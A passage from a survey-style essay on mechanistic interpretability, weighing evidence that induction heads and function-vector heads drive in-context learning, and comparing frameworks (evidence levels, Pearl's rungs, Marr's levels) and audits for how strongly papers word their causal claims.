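Induction heads might still be important during training. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept improving afterwards. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, but heads that ended as induction heads never had high function-vector scores. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction could be a stepping stone to the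 more complex mechanism. Ablating heads in a finished model can't test this, so they propose removing induction heads during training.

### Later evidence

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split in three more models. Ablating function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more, while ablating induction heads reduced token-loss difference more. Two of the models, one that had gained layers during training and one that ran the same layers repeatedly, relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did. After the first few tokens, function-vector heads mattered more for prediction, but induction heads eventually mattered more at later tokens. This helps explain the split, because token-loss difference compares the losses at tokens 50 and 500, so damage at one offsets damage at the other.

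Induction heads also have large effects in bigger models when the task is close to copying. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic token sequences, and severely impaired a 3-billion-parameter model. Ablating the same number of random heads had little effect. The 2022 paper lacked this kind of causal evidence for larger models, but the evidence covers only one artificial task.

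*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) zeroed only the strongest induction head in each of eight small models and measured a synthetic copying score. In three of the models, including Pythia-160M, the effect stood out from the effects of 24 random heads, but it was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Ablating the MLP layer at the same depth had a comparable or larger effect. In Pythia-70M, ablating the MLP layer changed the score by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for the head. The paper therefore concludes only that induction circuits play a causal part, not that they matter more than MLP layers.

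Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an induction head. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* found that the heads with the largest effects attend to the answers in the worked examples, much as induction heads might. But several don't show the induction pattern on random repeated tokens, so they fail the 2022 definition. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from "concept induction heads", which copy words or ideas spanning several tokens. It also describes work by Yang and colleagues that treats function-vector heads as "symbolic induction heads", which operate on abstract variables. If these count as induction heads, function-vector heads would support the original hypothesis, but the old ablations tested heads chosen by the narrower 2022 definition.

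Function-vector heads don't account for every few-shot task either. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts whose examples add 1 to every sum, such as "1 + 1 = 3". Path patching identified six heads, none of them function-vector heads, that appear to supply the extra 1 through a structure resembling induction. Ablating them made the model return to ordinary addition on every problem.

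The sixth argument, from small models to large ones, also looks weaker. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers to continue abstract patterns such as ABA and ABB. The models represented the rule similarly to large pretrained models, but seemed to apply it by rotating information within the residual stream instead of using the symbolic induction heads reported in pretrained models. The evidence for the rotation is mostly observational, but the difference shows that small and large models may solve similar tasks in different ways.

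### The claim level by level

| Level | Evidence | Scope | Strongest licensed claim | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A site carries causal information | Patching the signal from previous-token heads into induction heads' keys | GPT-2 small, IOI prompts | "The token after the first 'John' carries information that induction heads use." | The same patch on ordinary repeated text |
| A component mediates an effect | Ablations of induction heads | Small attention-only models; token-loss difference | "Almost all of the token-loss difference depends on what these heads write." | Ablations in the largest models, and a full account of how heads and MLP layers interact |
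| The weights implement a role | Matching and copying structure in the QK and OV matrices | Small attention-only models | "These heads find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what followed." | A weight analysis of models with MLP layers and of heads that match more abstract patterns |
| An experiment has isolated a path | Key composition in the weights; path patching in IOI | Two-layer models; GPT-2 small on IOI | "A previous-token head can direct an induction head's attention through its keys." | A patch of this connection on general text, and a comparison with the positional route |
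| The result generalises | Training curves for 34 models; ablations in 12 others | Models up to 13 billion parameters for the curves and 7 billion for the ablations | "Induction heads form in many models, but their importance depends on model size and on the measure of in-context learning." | Causal tests in much larger models, repeated training runs, and removal of the heads during training |

Rewritten to fit this evidence, "induction heads produce in-context learning" becomes:

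In small attention-only transformers, almost all of the improvement in prediction between the 50th and 500th token depends on induction heads. These heads find earlier patterns using information from previous-token heads. In the tested models with about 345 million to 7 billion parameters, ablating induction heads reduces this improvement more than ablating function-vector heads does. In those above 1 billion parameters, few-shot accuracy on the tested tasks depends much more on function-vector heads than on induction heads. It is unknown whether function-vector heads need induction heads to form.

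## Whether the levels form a ladder, and how papers word their claims

Olsson and colleagues showed that induction heads form in models with up to 13 billion parameters, but they didn't ablate the heads in the large ones. So they showed that the behaviour that defines the heads generalises to large models, but not that the heads affect the output there. The five levels therefore don't form a ladder, in which a result at one level would include everything at the levels below it.

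### Which levels imply others

If a component mediates an effect, its output is almost by definition a site that carries causal information, for the same prompts and the same kind of patch. For example, if restoring head 9.9's clean output raises the logit difference by 2.6, then that output is a site where a patch changes the answer, because both claims describe the same experiment. The reverse does not hold, because most sites in the residual stream only relay what earlier components wrote.

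Weights can implement an operation without affecting a task. Suppose a head's OV matrix adds 4 to the logit of any name that gets the head's full attention. If the head gives "Mary" only 0.1% of its attention on IOI prompts, it adds 0.004, and patching it changes the output very little. Head 10.2 in GPT-2 small is close to this case. It had little effect on IOI until researchers ablated the main name-copying heads, although its own weights didn't change. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists the absence of such dormant circuits among the assumptions behind activation patching.

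A stronger role claim is that a component performs its operation as part of the task. Even if this is true, patching the component alone may not change the output. For example, if the output is the majority vote of five identical components, it changes only when three or more are patched together.

Isolating a path also doesn't reveal what the components on it do. In the toy network from the section on paths, b = 2a, c = b and y = a + b + c. Suppose we replace c = b with c = b²/2. Both versions give c = 0 when a is 0 and c = 2 when a is 1, so every patch between these two inputs has the same result in both networks, including the path patch from b to c. Telling them apart requires a third input, such as a = 2, where c is 4 in the original network and 8 in the modified one. Similarly, in their work on IOI, Wang and colleagues first found the route from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers'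 queries, and needed a further experiment to learn that the signal carries both position and name.

A path from a component can exist even when ordinary patching of that component shows no effect, because its effects along two routes can cancel out.

Generalisation applies to a claim at any of the other levels, so it doesn't sit above them. In one Pythia model, the main steps of the IOI algorithm persisted after head 4.6 stopped copying names, so the claim that the model copies the name stayed true after the claim that head 4.6 copies it became false. If an algorithm persists, some components must carry it out, but we can't infer which ones. Similarly, Hu and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same activations learn different individual features but similar subspaces. A claim can also generalise because it is nearly trivial, as with the claim that patching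 the last position after the last layer gives full recovery.

The levels depend on each other only in narrow ways. If a component mediates an effect, it is a causal site. If it has a role in a task, then it, or a group that includes it, has an effect on the task. If components form a path, they transmit something along it. These dependences don't require researchers to gather evidence in a particular order. For example, McDougall and colleagues found copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 medium by examining the weights, before measuring the heads' effect on the task.

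### Pearl's three rungs

Joshi and colleagues apply Pearl's three-rung ladder to interpretability and argue that evidence on one rung never supports a claim on the next. Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets such a model to comply anyway.

| Rung | Question | Licensed claim | Not licensed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | "Refusal is decodable from this layer." | "This layer computes refusal." |
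| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | "Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions." | "This is the refusal mechanism", or "this will work on new jailbreaks." |
| Counterfactual | On a prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change would have caused refusal? | "In this run, the intervention would have caused refusal." | "The same change would work on other prompts." |

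A causal site, a mediating component and an isolated path all sit on the same rung, because the evidence for all three comes from interventions. Joshi and colleagues treat such differences as a matter of identification, meaning whether the evidence rules out other explanations for the same result. They compare the problem to telling apart two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them or picking them up shows no difference, but a magnet does. Similarly, the third input distinguishes the two versions of the toy network.

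Reading weights requires no intervention, so it counts as association, the lowest rung. This ranking is misleading for role claims. Wilson Wu and colleagues used the weights of networks trained on group operations to calculate guarantees that cover every possible input, whereas an ablation covers only the inputs tested.

The top rung is harder to apply. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we ask what it would have written if its layer-5 activation had come from a prompt about the Colosseum. Pearl's method for answering such counterfactual questions has three steps: infer the background conditions of the actual run, make the change, and predict the outcome with those conditions fixed. Joshi and colleagues say that standard patching performs only the second step.

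That seems too strict for a claim about a specific vector. A researcher can rerun the same prompt on the same weights with the replacement in place and read the output, so there are no hidden background conditions to infer. The objection is stronger for claims about concepts, because many different activations could count as "the model had recognised the request as harmful" and they might lead to different outputs. Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching gives the same answer as a full counterfactual analysis.

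### Schemes without a strict order

Hu and colleagues reject a fixed sequence. They propose five principles, with a sixth, P0, underlying the rest:

- **P0:** every conclusion depends on how the researcher measures.
- **P1:** the unit of explanation, such as a neuron, head or circuit, is itself a hypothesis.
- **P2:** information that a model represents may differ from information that it uses.
- **P3:** a component can be causally relevant without its role being known.
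- **P4:** knowing the roles of individual components leaves open how they depend on each other.
- **P5:** researchers should look for what stays the same across conditions, and then reconsider the unit they started with.

P2 to P5 roughly correspond to the levels from causal information to generalisation, and P0 corresponds to robustness. P1 has no corresponding level in the five-way division, but evidence that one attention head can perform several operations shows why P1 matters.

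The main disagreement is about P4. Hu and colleagues turn to organisation once components have candidate roles, whereas path patching can isolate a connection before anyone knows what it carries. P4 also requires more than a path. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, from a motor region of the mouse brain, neurons in both hemispheres show activity that predicts an upcoming movement. When researchers briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover by the end of the waiting period. Each hemisphere can apparently maintain the signal and restore it in the other, whereas an isolated path would show only that one hemisphere can influence the other.

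Another neuroscience example supports P3. Silencing a song region in zebra finches disrupts singing immediately, but birds with permanent damage to the region recover their singing. The sudden intervention also disrupts downstream circuits, so its immediate effect overstates the region's role. Ablations in language models can overstate a component's role in the same way.

Marr's levels, named after the neuroscientist David Marr, sort explanations by what they describe. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, apply a four-level version to factual recall:

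| Level | Description of factual recall |
|---|---|
| Computational problem | Given a subject and a relation, such as France and "capital", return the missing attribute |
| Algorithm | Boost attributes linked to the subject, to the relation and to both together, add up the results, and choose the highest |
| Basic operations | Look up stored values that match a pattern in the input |
| Implementation | MLP or attention layers perform the lookup |

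Marr's levels are not ranked by strength of evidence. A researcher could have excellent evidence about which layers matter and only a guess about the algorithm, or the reverse. They are therefore compatible with the five-way division, which could be applied to claims on any row of the table. Vilas and colleagues recommend working on several levels together, because findings on each level limit what is plausible on the others. They criticise interpretability studies that locate a component or map a circuit without specifying what operations it performs.

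A more recent scheme does impose an order. Mechanistic Validity, a project website last updated in May 2026, divides validity into five types, and its *Dependency Order* shows what each depends on. Researchers first define what they want to measure, then calibrate the instrument, establish a local result, and test whether it holds elsewhere. Interpretation comes last and depends on all the earlier steps.

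This order works well for checking a study, since there is little point in testing a result on new models if the instrument is unreliable. It is less convincing as a logical order, because Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the IOI circuit rates interpretive validity "strong" but external validity "weak", although interpretation is supposed to depend on external validity. Its overall verdict is "causally suggestive", approaching the next grade, "mechanistically supported".

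*Understanding AI from the Inside* evaluates methods on faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. The last has no counterpart among the five levels, because an account can be correct without being easy to understand. The review warns that any threshold for success may lack a theoretical basis and will need calibration.

### The pilot study of wording

Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026. They chose the papers to cover the main types of method, without formal sampling. They describe the data files as covering 57 annotated papers, not 50, and don't explain the difference.

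For each claim, the study recorded which rung the method reached and which rung the wording implied. "Predicts" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "computes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. The gap is how many rungs higher the wording is than the method. A patching result reported as "the circuit" has a gap of 1, and a probe result reported as "the model represents X" has a gap of 2.

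Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, extracted and coded the claims under human oversight. Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 41.1% had a gap of 1 and 12.4% had a gap of 2, or 53.5% in total (95% interval 44% to 63%). Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate of gaps, 64%, and applied papers the lowest, 35%. The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so the pressure to be brief doesn't explain the gaps.

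People checked 43 of the claims against the original papers and left 84% of them unchanged. Most of the corrections concerned where in the paper a claim appeared. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then coded all the claims using the same instructions, to test consistency. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% for DeepSeek V3 to 66% for Mistral Large. Opus 4.5 found a gap in 42%, compared with 53.5% in the original session. All seven models agreed on the rung of the wording for only 34% of claims. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.56, below the 0.6 threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. Agreement between models also doesn't prove accuracy, because their training data overlap.

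The coding rules also inflate the gaps. They treat "may encode" the same as "encodes", and "the circuit" as a claim of uniqueness even if the authors later mention other circuits. Recoding 12 claims that depended only on such conventions lowered the total to 47%. The coding instructions also place "encodes" on the top rung, while the paper's checklist for researchers places it on the bottom one, so "the model encodes X", based on a probe, has a gap of 2 by the first standard and none by the second.

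The study is good evidence that interpretability papers often use words that readers could take too strongly, but much weaker evidence that the share is about half.

### The audit of assumptions

Lin and Liu's audit of ten hand-picked papers covered four areas of research and relied on one coder. Besides the lack of any section on identification assumptions, it produced these results:

- Six papers discussed some assumptions, and four stated none.
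- None had what the coder considered a falsifiability test, though three had a partial sensitivity analysis.
- Five used a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating the two. Three did so with caveats. The two that kept them apart were both critiques of methods.

The coding seems harsh in places, since a paper can test an assumption without having a section about it. Wang and colleagues, for example, get no credit for a falsifiability test, although their completeness test could have counted against the circuit and did reveal large gaps.

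A follow-up with 30 papers and two human coders also found no sections on assumptions. This larger sample adds almost no evidence on that question, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, not the main text. The coders also disagreed often about partial disclosure, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26. Under a strict rule for settling disagreements, 19 papers counted as using a score in place of an identification argument, compared with 26 under a permissive rule.

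### Proposed remedies

Lin and Liu propose that papers making causal claims should do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. Name the strategy that supports a causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For every core assumption, provide a test, a sensitivity analysis, or a description of what would count against it.
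5. Explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

For IOI, they name three assumptions: that the circuit includes every relevant route, that patching doesn't activate parallel circuits, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. The second fails because backup heads respond when researchers noise the main name-copying heads. Disclosing that assumption would have warned readers that ordinary noising can hide much of what the main heads contribute.

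This proposal follows econometrics, where researchers state the assumptions behind a causal estimate so that others can dispute them. Lin and Liu accept that such sections could turn into boilerplate, and the fourth requirement is the best protection against this because a standard paragraph can't substitute for a test. Joshi and colleagues' checklist usefully adds the alternatives that the study didn't rule out and the settings to which its claim is limited.

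Lan and colleagues want auditing to continue after publication. They propose an online platform for replications, negative results and small corrections, which now tend to get lost in forum comments and private messages. Researchers would use these results to write and revise guidelines. Each claim would link to the experiments, plots and assumptions it depends on, and could receive a score based on them. If an assumption proved false, the scores of the claims that depend on it would fall, and the platform would alert anyone following those claims. Language models would help trace the links and suggest scores, and people would check both.

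Their example audit examines an invented study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The study measures only the probability of the label "urgent". Suppose a patch raises this from 20% to 30% and raises "non-urgent" from 30% to 45%. The study would report a gain, but the odds of "urgent" to "non-urgent" are still 2 to 3, so the patch hasn't shifted the decision toward "urgent". An auditor would notice this by calculating the logit difference, which stays the same.

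The platform would have helped with the dispute over group operations, which took a third paper to resolve. But it depends on users, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge, and it doesn't have any yet. The scores could also look more exact than they are, since researchers may disagree about what a claim depends on. Lan and colleagues would allow competing versions of the links and treat the scores only as suggestions.

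The third remedy is to decide in advance what result would count against a claim. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) includes falsifiability in its definition of the field. Vilas and colleagues recommend severe tests, which an incorrect account would probably fail. For factual recall, they suggest predicting which MLP vectors will respond to the subject and which attributes those vectors will promote. The predictions should differ from what the researcher would expect in an untrained model.

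The more severe a test is, the more strongly a pass supports the account. If a correct account passes 90% of the time and an incorrect one passes 60% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds in favour of the account by only 1.5. If an incorrect one passes 5% of the time, a pass multiplies them by 18. Setting the threshold beforehand, as Mahale did for the flip rate, prevents the researcher from choosing an easier test after seeing the results.

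### The pragmatic objection

Some researchers think much of this effort is misplaced. According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and others argued in 2025 that the field should choose measurable tasks that would help with an ultimate goal if solved, and judge methods by their performance on those tasks. If a technique reliably detects deception or stops a model from giving dangerous instructions, it may not matter whether anyone has identified the mechanism.

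The objection has a strong basis. Internal measures, such as how well a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations, provide little evidence about whether its features are the ones the model uses, and Joshi and colleagues agree. They also list practical successes that didn't require a fully identified mechanism, including vectors that induce refusal and concepts that were extracted from a chess program and helped grandmasters improve.

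They reply that success on a proxy task doesn't show when the method will work on the real one. If every harmful request in a benchmark is long, a length detector and a harm detector could both score 98%, but the length detector would fail on short harmful requests. Joshi and colleagues cite autoencoder-based probes that failed when the data changed, and model edits that failed on paraphrases. Lan and colleagues add that researchers need to define "it works", and that the benchmark has to resemble the conditions in which people will use the model.

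A pragmatist could accept all of this and test the detector on short requests too, which requires better benchmarks but no theory of the mechanism. The argument for understanding the mechanism is strongest where nobody can collect the new test cases in advance, as with jailbreaks that don't exist yet. Even there, Joshi and colleagues haven't shown that knowledge of a mechanism predicts failures better than varied testing does.

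### Uses that need only a low level

How much evidence a researcher needs depends on how they will use the finding. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about how precisely a method has to separate concepts. A classifier needs only directions that linearly separate two groups, even if each direction mixes several concepts. For steering, finding the subspace that contains a concept may be enough. They suggest that editing knowledge requires separating its individual elements.

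| Use | Evidence needed | Not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging inputs similar to those already tested | A probe that works, with regular checks as inputs change | Any causal claim |
| Steering a model | A site where the intervention works, and tests for side effects | The role of any component |
| Deleting a component to save computation | Ablation on every task that matters | The component's role, or the path it uses |
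| Correcting a fact | An edit that works on paraphrases and leaves related facts alone | Proof of where the model stored the fact |
| Documenting how a high-risk system decides | An account that other competent analysts would reach | A list of every component involved |
| Predicting behaviour on inputs that nobody can test | A role or algorithm, with reasons to expect it to hold there | The same components in every model |
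| Ruling out a second route to a dangerous behaviour | Evidence about all the routes, including dormant ones | A full account of the routes that are harmless |

For the first four uses, a researcher can measure success directly and stop there. The documentation case is less clear, because the EU AI Act requires enough transparency for users to interpret a system's output, but Lan and colleagues note that it is vague about how much is enough. Evidence about mechanisms could add the most in the last two cases, because no benchmark can contain all the inputs that matter. The claim that no second route exists is also the hardest to support, since a dormant route may have no measurable effect until something activates it.
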